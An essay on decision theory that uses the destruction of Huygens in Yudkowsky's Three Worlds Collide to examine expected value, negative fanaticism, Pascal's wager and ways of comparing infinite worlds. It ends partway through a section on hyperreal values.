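# Sacrificing a population to prevent a harm that might have no limit: expected value and its paradoxes

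## The choice between a certain catastrophe and a speculative larger one

Philosophers and mathematicians have argued since the seventeenth century about how much weight to give an unlikely but enormous gain or loss. The oldest famous example is Pascal's wager, which weighs a chance of eternal happiness against ordinary worldly interests. The sacrifice case is a harsher version, in which someone must choose between the certain death of N people and a probability p that an expanding threat will harm M others, where M may be vastly larger than N or even infinite. If we multiply each harm by its probability, the sacrifice has the smaller expected harm whenever M is large enough, however small p may be. Most people find that hard to accept, but it is difficult to say where the reasoning goes wrong, if it does.

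### The destruction of Huygens

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), written to illustrate points about metaethics and rational conduct, gives a detailed fictional example. The crew of a human starship meets two alien species at an exploding star. One species, the Superhappies, has far better technology than humanity and wants to rid the universe of suffering. In the instalment *Three Worlds Decide*, the Superhappies announce that they will remove bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles from human life. They will also have humans adopt a version of the other aliens' custom of eating their young, but at a stage before the young become conscious. The crew cannot fight the Superhappies off. But the ship's engineer discovers that an ordinary stardrive can make a star explode, and when a star explodes, the routes ships use to travel between it and other stars disappear.

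In the ending that Yudkowsky labelled the true one, the crew uses this weapon on Huygens, a star whose planet of fifteen billion people lies between the aliens and Earth. The crew gives the planet three hours and forty-one minutes' warning. Its president protests that this is too short to evacuate even a tenth of the children, while eight hours would let ships from Earth evacuate everybody. Her adviser replies that the whole future of humanity is at stake, and begins to say that any added probability of the aliens arriving in the extra time is too much. The president asks whether this means she should "shut up and multiply", and refuses. She says that nobody knows whether the aliens are close behind, and that nobody has ever tested the method. It might produce a flare that burns the planet without destroying the star, killing billions for nothing. She demands nine hours and threatens to destroy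 the ship. The adviser sedates her, and the star explodes.

Her objections deserved more consideration. The Superhappies had told the crew that they expected to spend several weeks on the other species before turning to humanity, but the crew does not tell her this. Even if a hundred times as many people live elsewhere as on Huygens, and being altered is counted as no better than death, waiting for a full evacuation would have to raise the chance that the aliens arrive first by about one percentage point before acting at once had the higher expected value. That is a large increase for a delay of a few hours, given that the aliens estimated weeks and the crew considers them poor liars.

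Readers raised other difficulties in the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, before the story's ending appeared. One reader, who was not entirely opposed to the aliens' offer, proposed blowing up Huygens but then hesitated, writing that the answer depended on how many people lived there and how confident one could be that the aliens had no other means of travel. Another pointed out that there might be undiscovered routes. Yudkowsky thought a second meeting exceedingly unlikely once the star was gone. He can stipulate that in his own story, but a real decision-maker would have to estimate the probability.

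### The general case

Let q be the residual probability, the chance that the threat expands even after the sacrifice. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the harm as death and assume that the N people would die in the expansion too.

If the decision-maker refrains, N + M people die with probability p, so the expected number of deaths is p(N + M). If the decision-maker goes ahead, N people die for certain and M others die with probability q, which makes N + qM. The sacrifice therefore lowers expected deaths when

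N + qM < p(N + M), which rearranges to **(p − q)M > (1 − p)N**.

The left side is the expected number of other people the sacrifice saves, and the right side is the expected number of the N people who would have lived without it.

The president's doubt about the pursuit lowers p, while her doubt about the weapon raises q towards p. If the weapon works with probability r, and the threat has no other route, then q = (1 − r)p and the left side, (p − q)M, shrinks to rpM. If the weapon never works, q equals p, and for any finite M the population is sacrificed without reducing the expected harm from the threat.

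If N = 15 billion, p = one in a million and q = 0, then M must exceed about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ (fifteen quadrillion) people, the combined population of a million planets as populous as Huygens. The thresholds for other probabilities are as follows.

| Probability p of expansion | M must exceed, if q = 0 | M must exceed, if q = p/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹² |
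| 1 in a million | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.5 × 10²² | 3 × 10²² |

Suppose sacrificing N people lowers the probability of a larger catastrophe from p to q. If p is small, the sacrifice reduces expected deaths only when the larger catastrophe would kill more than roughly N / (p − q) people. This threshold is twice as high if the sacrifice removes half the risk as it is if the sacrifice removes all of it. The threshold grows as p shrinks, but it is always finite.

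Fifteen quadrillion is also a more plausible number than it may seem. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2026) considers a human future with 10 billion lives per century for the next billion years. That totals 10¹⁷ lives, more than six times the threshold for a one-in-a-million probability. However, most of those people do not exist yet, and someone who believes that preventing a life harms nobody would leave them out of M.

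The harm need not be death, as the story shows. Let h be the badness of altering one person, measured against one death. If the expansion would alter the N people as well, the condition becomes (p − q)hM > (1 − ph)N. When p is small, a decision-maker who sets h at one hundredth needs roughly a hundred times as many potential victims to justify the sacrifice. If the decision-maker considers the alteration harmless, h is zero and no finite number of potential victims is enough.

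If M is infinite and losses are again counted in deaths, the left side of the original inequality is infinite whenever p is greater than q, while the right side cannot exceed N. Expected value then favors the sacrifice for any p greater than q, whether N is fifteen billion or fifteen trillion, and whether the gap between p and q is one in ten or one in a googol. It would also rule out the president's nine-hour delay if waiting added any chance of the infinite loss. Nick Bostrom's case of a million ruined species, discussed in the next section, is of this kind.

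If the sacrifice is certain to prevent the unlimited harm (q is zero), it has N expected deaths and refraining has infinitely many, so the comparison is clear. If the harm could still happen after the sacrifice (q is above zero), both options have infinite expected deaths and the totals tie. Preferring the sacrifice then requires a further rule that a smaller chance of infinite loss is better than a larger one. This rule is plausible, but it does not follow from adding up expected deaths.

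### Expected value, expected utility and losses without a limit

The calculation with N and M is an expected value calculation. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that an option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On expected value theory, the option with the higher sum is better. A decision-maker who follows this rule is neutral about risk and counts a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths the same as one certain death.

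Expected utility is calculated like expected value, but with a utility function that may weigh large gains and losses less than proportionally. Orthodox decision theory requires only that a person's choices maximise the expectation of some such function. As Tarsney stresses, this allows much more latitude than maximising expected value does, because two people can agree on how bad every outcome is and still accept different risks.

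Suppose a decision-maker counts the square root of the number of deaths. With N = 15 billion, p = one in a million and q = 0, M must now exceed about 1.5 × 10²² instead of 1.5 × 10¹⁶. The threshold is a million times higher but still finite, and a large enough M can outweigh the certain deaths for any positive p, however small. Preventing this requires a cap on how much any outcome can count, known as bounded utility, which is one of the limits that a later section examines.

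Stakes can lack a limit in two ways. An infinite loss is a single outcome worse than any finite loss, such as endless torment or the death of infinitely many people. Losses are unbounded when each is finite but a worse one is always possible. If every death counts equally and populations have no maximum size, losses from deaths are unbounded even though every death toll is finite.

An infinite loss causes problems even in a choice with only two possible outcomes. Finite considerations stop mattering, and options with different chances of the loss can tie. Losses that are finite but have no upper limit are easier to handle in simple cases, since every row of the table has a definite threshold. They cause problems when a single option has infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a threat kills 2 people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without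 end. The number killed is certain to be finite, but each possibility adds one expected death, so the expected number of deaths is infinite.

This is the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738, with deaths in place of winnings. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue that infinite utilities do not cause the paradox. They imagine Lin, who is neutral about risk and values each extra dollar as much as the last. Lin ranks the gamble above every finite sum of money, but below any prize worth more than all finite sums, because the gamble is sure to pay out something finite. So no sure thing, finite or infinite, is worth exactly as much to her as the gamble, and allowing infinite values does not solve the problem. Someone who argues that the universe can hold only finitely many victims therefore rules out an infinite loss, but must still say whether there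 is a largest possible finite loss.

### Positive and negative fanaticism

Philosophers use *fanaticism* as a technical term for the willingness to let any probability, however small, outweigh any certainty if enough is at stake. The introductory article *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines the positive form, which concerns gains, as the claim that for any probability p above zero and any finite utility u, there is some utility U large enough that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain.

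Tarsney defines negative fanaticism as a thesis about what rationality requires. For any very good outcome, any very bad outcome, and any probability p above zero, the thesis is that some third outcome is so terrible that a rational person must accept the very bad outcome for certain rather than a gamble with probability p of the terrible outcome and the very good one otherwise. The thesis does not specify which loss is terrible enough. It concerns losses that are finite but unbounded, so whether it is true does not depend on one's view of infinite losses.

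A sacrifice case with q = 0 has this structure. The very bad outcome is N deaths, the very good one is that everybody lives, and the terrible one is N + M deaths. When q is above zero, the case no longer fits, because the sacrifice doesn't guarantee a particular outcome. The decision-maker is then comparing two gambles and needs a more general principle about small differences in probability, which Tarsney treats separately.

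Tarsney remarks that many people will find negative fanaticism less counterintuitive than the positive form. In his example of the positive form, humanity would have to give up a guaranteed utopia lasting hundreds of millions of years for a one-in-a-googol chance of something better, and all life on Earth would be annihilated if the gamble failed. Accepting a certain loss to avoid a remote disaster looks more like buying insurance. Beckstead and Thomas, who call almost the same idea "recklessness", disagree. For many sources of value, they judge it roughly as counterintuitive as the positive form. They describe the negative form as preferring many years of certain suffering to an arbitrarily small probability of sufficiently many more years of suffering.

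Much may depend on the size of the certain loss. When the loss is small, negative fanaticism looks like prudence, but Beckstead and Thomas describe a certain loss that is itself dreadful. Fifteen billion deaths are such a loss, so the comparison with insurance offers little support to the crew at Huygens, whatever support it gives negative fanaticism in general.

### Ranking, probability and permission

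The president and her adviser are arguing over three separate questions as if they were one. One is how to rank risks, or whether the sacrifice would be the better prospect if everybody agreed on N, M, p and q. Fanaticism and its rivals are answers to this question, and the adviser assumes a fanatical answer when she treats any increase in probability as decisive.

The president mostly argues about what probability the threat deserves, so even a convinced fanatic could side with her. A fanatic need not believe that the aliens are coming, or that an untested weapon will stop them. The estimate matters even more when M is infinite, because the decision then depends entirely on whether p is greater than q. A decision-maker who is wrong about which option carries the smaller risk will choose the wrong one, and N lives will be lost.

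Killing a population may be wrong even if it increases total expected value. Beckstead and Thomas offer a theory of how good prospects are, but say they are not committed to the view that one ought always to choose the best prospect. Many moral theories place constraints on killing that hold even when breaking them would save more people. Spending money on asteroid defences can also lead to deaths, since the same money could have gone to hospitals, but the people who build the defences do not kill the patients. The crew at Huygens, by contrast, kills the people who cannot leave in time, without their consent.

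## How an infinite loss outweighs every finite one

When M is infinite, the sacrifice case depends on how probabilities combine with infinity. The simplest way to represent an infinite loss is to add a single quantity, ∞, to the ordinary numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the usual rules. Adding any ordinary number to ∞ gives ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by any positive number, however small. By convention, zero times ∞ is zero.

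Subtracting ∞ from ∞ has no defined answer. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) shows why with a world that contains infinitely many items worth +k and infinitely many worth −k. If we group them as (k + k − k) + (k + k − k) + …, each bracket is worth k and the total grows to plus infinity. If we group the same items as (k − k − k) + (k − k − k) + …, each bracket is worth −k and the total falls to minus infinity. Neither grouping is more correct than the other, so the world has no defined total.

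These rules explain why the sacrifice has the smaller expected loss when q is zero but only ties with refraining when q is above zero. When q is above zero, the expected losses are N + q × ∞ and p × ∞, which both equal ∞. The options tie even if the sacrifice cuts the risk from nine in ten to one in a trillion. They also tie if the weapon never works, so killing fifteen billion people for nothing counts as no worse than leaving them alone. The decision-maker also can't calculate how much harm the sacrifice prevents, because that would be ∞ − ∞.

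Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, produce the same failures with coin tosses. In their first three gambles, heads brings infinite utility, while tails brings nothing in one, a gain of 10,000 in another and a loss of 10,000 in the last. The gamble with the extra gain is plainly the best, but all three have the same infinite expected utility. They then put an infinite loss on tails. A coin biased nine to one towards the infinite gain is surely better than one biased nine to one towards the infinite loss, yet both have an expected utility of ∞ − ∞.

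Orthodox decision theory avoids these problems by excluding infinite utilities. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that the theory's standard versions include a continuity axiom. Applied to losses, the axiom says that if one death is worse than none and better than some catastrophe, then some chance of the catastrophe is as bad as one certain death. If the catastrophe is infinitely bad, no such chance exists, because any positive probability of it is worse than one certain death and a probability of zero is better.

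Someone who accepts the axiom can conclude that she does not care infinitely about heaven or hell. Bostrom points out that anyone who thinks the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts cannot avoid infinite values this way. If each death is as bad as the last, infinitely many deaths add up to an infinite loss, whatever anyone prefers.

### Pascal's wager and the mixed-strategy objection

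The most famous argument from an infinite stake concerns a gain. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, left it among the unfinished notes published as the *Pensées*. He held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everybody has to live one way or the other. To wager for God is to take up, until death, a way of life that fosters belief. In modern terms his choice looks like this, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite values:

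| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If God exists with probability p, wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁, where f₁ is the finite utility of wagering for God if God does not exist. This sum is infinite for any positive p, while wagering against God has a finite expected utility. Pascal concludes that a rational person must wager for God, however unlikely it is that God exists.

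Many critics dispute the entries in the table or the probability, but Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants Pascal all of his premises and argues that the conclusion still does not follow. He builds on a point that Antony Duff made in 1986. If you toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected utility is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is infinite. You could also wager for God only if a die lands six, or only if your lottery ticket wins. Decision theorists call these mixed strategies, and each has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright.

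Hájek then observes that almost anything a person does is a gamble of this sort. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes for a beer may still end up wagering for God, and even a committed devil worshipper has some chance of it. Multiplying any of these chances by infinity gives infinity, so every act has the highest possible expected utility. The wager seemed so powerful because the size of the probability didn't matter, but for the same reason it gives no grounds for choosing one act over another.

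The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence by the philosopher Bradley Monton. He argues that if your coin lands tails, you are back where you started, and whatever made it reasonable to toss the coin once makes it reasonable to toss it again. You will then almost certainly wager for God in the end. In reply, the philosopher Robertson described a series of dice with 4 sides, then 9, then 16 and so on. Someone who wagers for God only when a die lands on one chosen face has an even chance of ever doing so. Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealised person could fit uncountably many throws into any stretch of time, and would then be certain to wager for God at some point. These arguments concern where a long run of gambles leads. They don't lower the expected utility of a single toss, which Hájek's objection relies on.

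George Schlesinger proposed a simpler repair, which is to choose the act most likely to secure the prize when expected utilities are infinite. Hájek finds this plausible at first sight, but it is an additional principle that Pascal never states.

### When the infinity is a threat

An infinite loss changes the effect of mixing options. Suppose the sacrifice is certain to work, and the crew at Huygens tosses a coin to decide whether to carry it out. On tails they refrain, and the risk p of an infinite loss remains. The expected loss of tossing the coin is therefore infinite, while the expected loss of the sacrifice is N. Even a small chance of an infinite loss makes a gamble as bad as the worst option, just as a small chance of an infinite gain made one as good as the best. If one option carries no risk of an infinite loss, it beats every mixture with a risky one, and the argument for choosing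 it is valid.

Hájek and Jackson report that Hájek used this difference in 2018 to offer a valid version of the wager in which damnation has a utility of minus infinity. They doubt that this version is faithful to Pascal, who wrote that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. *A Thoroughly Modern Wager* defends the infinite penalty, arguing that the reasons for treating salvation as infinitely good apply equally to treating damnation as infinitely bad.

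But no real option is completely safe. The weapon at Huygens was untested, the aliens might have had another route, and some other limitless threat might appear a million years later. Many philosophers think that a rational person gives zero probability only to contradictions, and a weapon failing is not a contradiction. If q is always above zero, the mixed-strategy objection returns, because every act has an infinitely negative expected value, just as every act had an infinitely positive one in Pascal's case. Expected value then can't help anyone decide whether to kill fifteen billion people. Believing in an infinite gain as well as an infinite threat doesn't help, since every expected value is then ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

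The adviser at Huygens therefore cannot justify the attack by expected loss alone. That is a real gap in her argument, but Beckstead and Thomas show how to fill it. They reject the view that all prospects involving infinite payoffs are equally good, and their reasoning about gains carries over to losses. Suppose that the threat expands after the sacrifice only in circumstances where it would have expanded anyway. The possibilities then divide into two groups:

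- With probability q, the threat expands whatever the crew does. Both options then end in the same infinite loss, because the expansion would also kill the N people if the crew had spared them. The two options are equally bad.
- With probability 1 − q, the sacrifice prevents any expansion and costs N lives. In these circumstances refraining leaves a chance of (p − q)/(1 − q) that the infinite loss occurs.

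If p is greater than q, the sacrifice in the second group brings a finite loss and no risk of an infinite one, while refusing it brings a positive chance of an infinite loss. Anyone who accepts the basic case for the sacrifice must prefer it there. The two options are equally good in the first group, so the sacrifice is better overall. This last step assumes that an option is better overall if it is at least as good as the other when some proposition is true and better when that proposition is false. That principle is hard to object to here.

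The assumption about when the threat expands is easier to question. If exploding a star might provoke an expansion that would not otherwise happen, the options in the first group are no longer equal, and the crew needs another way to weigh the two risks.

Other authors reach the same ranking by changing the arithmetic. Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole, and the hyperreal numbers allow a similar repair. Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) replaces ordinary utilities with relative ones. Hájek thinks that no such repair can save Pascal's own argument. Pascal believed salvation was the best thing possible, so adding one to its value must make no difference, but halving its probability must make a difference. Hájek sees no prospect of a quantity that behaves in both ways.

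This dilemma does not affect the sacrifice case. Someone who fears an infinite harm need not claim that it is the worst harm possible, and can reasonably think that the same harm plus fifteen billion deaths would be worse. The mixed-strategy objection is therefore a serious problem for Pascal, but the adviser can answer it by adding a principle that ranks smaller chances of infinite loss above larger ones. She can then recommend the attack again, although we have yet to see what else the principle commits her to.

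### Bostrom's extended decision rule

Bostrom examines a rule of this kind, which he calls the extended decision rule. He considers it as a remedy for infinitarian paralysis, the result that no finite act changes the total value of a world that already contains infinite good and infinite bad. The rule has two steps:

1. For each available act, take the probability that the world will contain infinite good and at most finite bad. Subtract the probability that it will contain infinite bad and at most finite good. Keep the acts for which this difference is largest.
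2. If more than one act is left, choose among them by expected value, calculated on the assumption that the world is finite.

The first step generalises Schlesinger's proposal to cover penalties as well as prizes. The second uses finite values to break ties. Jackson and Rogers defend a similar priority for Pascal's wager, in which finite consequences matter only when the infinite ones are balanced.

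In the sacrifice case, suppose that no infinite good is possible and that the expansion would bring endless suffering. The first step gives the sacrifice a score of −q and refraining a score of −p, so the rule requires the sacrifice whenever q is smaller than p. N matters only if p and q are exactly equal, in which case the second step applies and the population lives.

Infinite good complicates this. Let g be the chance of infinite good if the crew refrains and g′ the chance if it goes ahead. The rule then requires the sacrifice when

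**p − q > g − g′**.

If destroying Huygens reduces the risk of infinite harm by one in a billion but reduces the chance of infinite good by two in a billion, the rule forbids it. The deaths of the fifteen billion people can affect the decision only by changing these two probabilities.

If the universe already contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, an expansion that harms infinitely many more leaves it in the same category under the first step, which therefore gives that threat no weight. So a rule that lets the slightest risk of infinite harm justify any finite sacrifice can also ignore an infinite harm, depending on what exists elsewhere.

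Bostrom illustrates the rule with an act that raises the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001 per cent, with no offsetting effect on the probability of infinite bad, but is certain to lay waste to a million human species across the galaxy. The rule makes this act obligatory, although it is almost certain to achieve nothing. Because the first step subtracts one probability from the other, an equally small reduction in the chance of infinite bad would justify the same destruction. Under the rule, insuring against a disaster is therefore no more reasonable than gambling on a prize.

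Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem. He argues that aggregative theories already face a version of it when the stakes are finite, but that infinite stakes make it worse. When someone proposes a terrible sacrifice to save a billion lives, a critic can often reply that it is too unlikely to work. If the stakes are infinite, the critic would have to show that the chance of success is smaller than every positive number, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could justify such confidence.

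Bostrom's second complaint is that the rule also governs ordinary choices. Any coherent story in which an act leads to infinite good or bad presumably deserves some positive probability, and under the rule the balance of these stories settles what to do before any finite consideration counts. A defender might accept the verdict about the million species because nobody will ever face that choice, and some philosophers tolerate strange answers in bizarre cases, but that reply doesn't cover everyday decisions. The defences that follow try to show that the results would be less alarming than this suggests.

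### Do opposite possibilities cancel?

One defence is that for every strange scenario in which a terrible act brings about infinite good, we can imagine an equally probable one in which the same act brings about infinite bad. Critics of Pascal have long made a related point about rival gods. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way, and we can easily invent a god who rewards what another punishes. If the possibilities balance, the first step of the rule ends in a tie, and the choice depends on finite considerations.

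Bostrom replies that the opposing probabilities would have to balance exactly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond". A person bases these probabilities on how simple the hypotheses seem, loose analogies, what various authorities have said and vague hunches. It would be almost miraculous if these influences always cancelled exactly. Any remainder would determine what the rule recommends, however large the finite loss. The defence may even make matters worse, because a decision-maker who has cancelled everything she can would then be sacrificing populations on the slightest hunch.

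This reply seems right if everybody has exact probabilities. Perhaps nobody does, and the most anyone can give is a range that includes both a small increase and a small decrease in the chance of an infinite loss. But such a range is not a tie, so the second step does not apply. Beckstead and Thomas worry that imprecision about infinite payoffs would tend to make almost any option permissible. That would release the crew from a duty to destroy Huygens without giving them a reason not to.

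The symmetry is also least convincing when a decision-maker has evidence of a particular threat. The crew has met the aliens and heard their plans. The crew can imagine that the explosion would attract something worse, or that the people of Huygens would one day have saved everyone else, but nothing suggests that these possibilities are exactly as likely as the one they fear. Cancellation might stop people from acting on idle fantasies, but it does little to protect the population in a sacrifice case, where someone has a specific reason to fear the expansion.

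### Does the likeliest route to infinite value favour ordinary decency?

The other defence is that infinite considerations clearly favour roughly what common morality already recommends, rather than balancing out. Bostrom calls the claims it depends on "empirical stabilizing assumptions" because they keep the rule's advice close to common morality and could turn out to be false.

He gives two examples. In the theological one, humanity is the only intelligent species in a finite universe, and God holds it collectively responsible. If people together show enough moral merit, they will all live forever in heaven. Otherwise, God will end the world. In the naturalistic one, our descendants discover new physics that lets them create infinitely many people. Ending world hunger seems more likely than genocide to produce a civilisation that survives long enough to do this and uses its power well.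 The discovery's improbability does not matter, because the rule only compares how likely each act makes it.

Applied to Huygens, the naturalistic assumption has a surprising effect. Let c be the chance that an unharmed humanity would eventually create infinite good. Suppose that losing Huygens, with one per cent of humanity, lowers that chance by one per cent, that an altered humanity would never create infinite good, and that the sacrifice is certain to work. If the alteration is only a finite harm, the first step gives these scores:

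- sacrifice: 0.99c
- refrain: (1 − p)c

The sacrifice scores higher only if p is above one per cent. The value of c makes no difference, whether infinite good is likely or extremely unlikely. Without the assumption, any reduction in risk would justify any sacrifice, but the rule now has a fairly demanding threshold.

However, this works only because the aliens threaten to prevent an infinite good. If their expansion is itself an infinite harm, the score for refraining falls to (1 − p)c − p, and the sacrifice scores higher when p exceeds 0.01c/(1 + c). If c is one in a million, that threshold is about one in a hundred million. The threshold falls as c falls, so the people of Huygens have less protection when an infinite good is less likely. An isolated planet whose inhabitants would never contribute to the wider future would have no protection in either version.

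Bostrom is similarly cautious. He allows that the rule may not have very radical practical results. People following it might mostly investigate infinite possibilities, or build a richer and better educated society that could investigate them later. But he thinks the fanaticism problem remains for anyone unwilling to commit to a stabilizing assumption, and he is unsure whether a strong enough assumption is true.

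He also objects to the reasons the rule gives. If genocide is wrong ultimately because it lowers the chance of infinite good, then its wrongness depends on a remote connection that further evidence might weaken. "Could the wrongness of genocide really dangle on such a dainty thread?" he asks. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection with milder examples. The main reason to avoid smoking might become the chance to live until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

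They add a case in which no stabilizing assumption would help. A future civilisation has reached the limits of technology and is very confident, though not certain, that infinite value is impossible. It can spend its resources on an excellent but finite utopia, or on research into infinite value. People who put infinite value first would choose the research and continue it even as they became steadily surer that it was hopeless. This seems a mistake even though it requires no deaths.

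Bostrom finds the outlook "slightly more hopeful" for theories that limit what anyone may do in pursuit of value. Such a theory would first rule out unjustified killing, for example, and then apply the extended decision rule only to the remaining acts. It could use a weaker assumption about where infinite value is likely to come from, since fewer terrible acts would still be available. He expects some assumption would still be necessary unless the theory included a great many prohibitions.

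## Comparing outcomes when infinitely many others already exist

So far the infinite harm has been an addition to an otherwise finite world. But if infinitely many people exist to be harmed, the world already contains all their happiness and misery. Anyone who takes M to be infinite must therefore compare outcomes that are infinite even without the harm.

### Infinitarian paralysis

Bostrom thinks we probably live in a world that contains infinitely many things of at least some fixed positive value, such as happy lives, and infinitely many things that are bad by at least the same amount. In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson (2020) notes that two widely accepted physical theories, the inflationary view and the flat-lambda model, both predict infinitely many instances of every small-scale event that matters morally.

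A world with infinitely many people still holds infinite good and infinite bad after fifteen billion deaths, and the balance between them is still undefined. If the value of an act depends on the total, ending world hunger and causing a famine are equally good. This problem, called infinitarian paralysis, led Bostrom to consider the extended decision rule. Switching to averages doesn't help, because an act that affects finitely many people cannot shift an average over infinitely many. Being unsure whether the world is infinite doesn't help either, since any positive probability that it is leaves the expected total undefined.

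In the previous section, an infinite M seemed to require the sacrifice whatever the size of N. But if infinitely many others already exist, the deaths of the N people don't change the total value, so by that measure the crew at Huygens could kill them for no reason. The expansion doesn't change the total either. If it ruins infinitely many lives and leaves infinitely many good and bad ones elsewhere, the total is undefined before and after. Comparing totals therefore no longer gives the adviser a reason to attack or the president a reason to resist.

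A natural reply is to count only what an act changes and ignore the total, which seems right when the act's effects are finite. Joe Carlsmith puts this in *On infinite ethics* as "Size of drop, not size of bucket." Bostrom objects that nobody can be certain their effects are finite, and any positive probability of changing infinitely many lives by some fixed amount makes the expected change infinite or undefined. In a sacrifice case with infinite M, the possibility of changing infinitely many lives is the reason for considering the sacrifice, so the crew needs a way to compare infinite changes with finite ones.

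### Comparing worlds place by place

In 1997 the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed rules for comparing outcomes in such cases. Bostrom explains the rules with short sequences of numbers, where each number is the value at one location, such as a person, a planet or a day.

The basic idea is that if two worlds have the same locations, and one is better on every finite set of them, then it is better overall. This ranks 2, 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1, 1, …, although both add up to infinity. It does not rank 2, 2, 2, 2, … against 1, 3, 1, 1, …, because the second world is ahead at the second location. Under a stronger rule, one world is better if, whatever finite set we start from, we can add finitely many locations so that it is ahead and stays ahead however many more, finitely, we add. This rule ranks the first world higher, because it is ahead on every finite set of three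 or more locations.

Suppose Huygens is the first in an endless row of equally populous planets. A living planet counts as 1 and a dead one as 0.

| Outcome | Huygens | Planet 2 | Planet 3 | Planet 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody lives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| The sacrifice works | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| The threat expands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

The stronger rule ranks these three outcomes from best to worst in the order shown. Killing the population for nothing makes the world worse, and the expansion is worse still, so the paralysis no longer arises for these outcomes.

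Harder cases arise when each of two worlds is better than the other at infinitely many locations. Suppose an immortal person can have days worth 3, 2, 3, 2, … or 4, 0, 4, 0, …. The first life seems better, but a finite set made up mostly of odd-numbered days favours the second, and we can make any finite set favour it by adding enough odd-numbered days. If we must add up the days in order, the running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10, … and 4, 4, 8, 8, …, and the first life is always ahead from the fourth day. Economists call this test the overtaking criterion. As Ord (2025) states it in *Evaluating the Infinite*, one stream is better than another if there is a time after which its running total stays higher.

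The order of the locations now matters morally, which is awkward. Bostrom imagines a hotel with infinitely many rooms where the guests' happiness runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … by room number. If the guests swap rooms, the pattern can become 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …. Under a rule that takes the rooms in order, this is a loss, though no guest is less happy.

A more serious limitation for the crew is that these rules rank outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. Refraining is a gamble between the best outcome in the table and the worst, and the sacrifice ranks between them. The crew cannot work out from that ranking alone what chance of the worst outcome is worth accepting. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, notes that few proposals for ranking infinite worlds supply the numerical values that an expected value calculation needs.

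### Wilkinson's expansionist view

The answer can depend on whether the locations are people or places. *On infinite ethics* gives an example, adapted from the philosopher James Cain, in which infinitely many immortal people all start out happy. Each day, one more of them becomes sad forever. On any given day only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy, but each person is happy for a finite time and then sad for eternity. Similarly, a threat that reaches one more planet each year could eventually harm every planet, even though it has harmed only finitely many by any given date.

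Carlsmith thinks people matter more than times. Wilkinson argues for counting places, or more exactly positions in space and time. In his example infinitely many people stand in a line, and you must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed. Losing every fifth seems clearly better. But suppose we hold that a world is better whenever it is better for some people and worse for none. Call the two outcomes Half (every second person dies) and Fifth. Wilkinson shows that we can rearrange the people to make two more worlds:

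- Half′ has the same pattern of deaths along the line as Half, but is better than Fifth for some people and worse for nobody.
- Fifth′ has the same pattern as Fifth, but is worse than Half for some people and better for nobody.

If Fifth is at least as good as Half, then Fifth′ must be at least as good as Half′, because the patterns match. But Half is better than Fifth′, and Half′ is better than Fifth, so the ranking is circular. A similar construction rules out the opposite ranking. Someone who counts by people must therefore say that Fifth and Half cannot be compared, and Wilkinson expects this problem to affect most of our choices.

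His alternative, expansionism, adds up the value inside a sphere around a point in space and time. One world is better than another if, from every starting point, its total eventually becomes and stays higher as the sphere grows. By this measure, letting every fifth person die is better than letting every second person die.

Wilkinson then finds that random effects pose a serious difficulty for such comparisons. Suppose Rita can either finish a paper that will save k people or watch television. Either choice slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and these effects continue forever. The difference between the two worlds starts at k and then moves up or down at random. Such a random walk is certain to return to zero again and again, however large k is, so neither world stays ahead permanently. Destroying a planet would surely have random effects like these too.

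To deal with this, Wilkinson compares the accumulated area between the two running totals, so that a large or lengthy lead counts for more than a small or brief one. This settles some simpler cases. For example, if a family moves house and celebrates every future Christmas at the new address, the rule judges the outcome neither better nor worse. He also argues that the revised rule is certain to rank Rita's two worlds, because the chance of the area staying within any fixed bounds shrinks to zero. This argument seems to fail, because a long enough run of luck for one world can outweigh all the area accumulated before it. Such runs keep occurring on both sides, so the area swings between larger and larger positive and negative values and never settles. Random effects therefore still stop the rule from ranking the worlds by what actually happens, though they may be less of a problem if we compare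 probabilities, as Tarsney and Wilkinson later do.

### Hyperreal and surreal values

Ord's method gives each infinite world a number, so that probabilities can multiply it. It uses the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small quantities. For a stream of values the method has three steps:

1. Put the values in order, for instance 1, 1, 1, ….
2. Write down the running totals, here 1, 2, 3, ….
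3. Treat the whole sequence of running totals as a single number. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is the infinite number ω.

| Values in order | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
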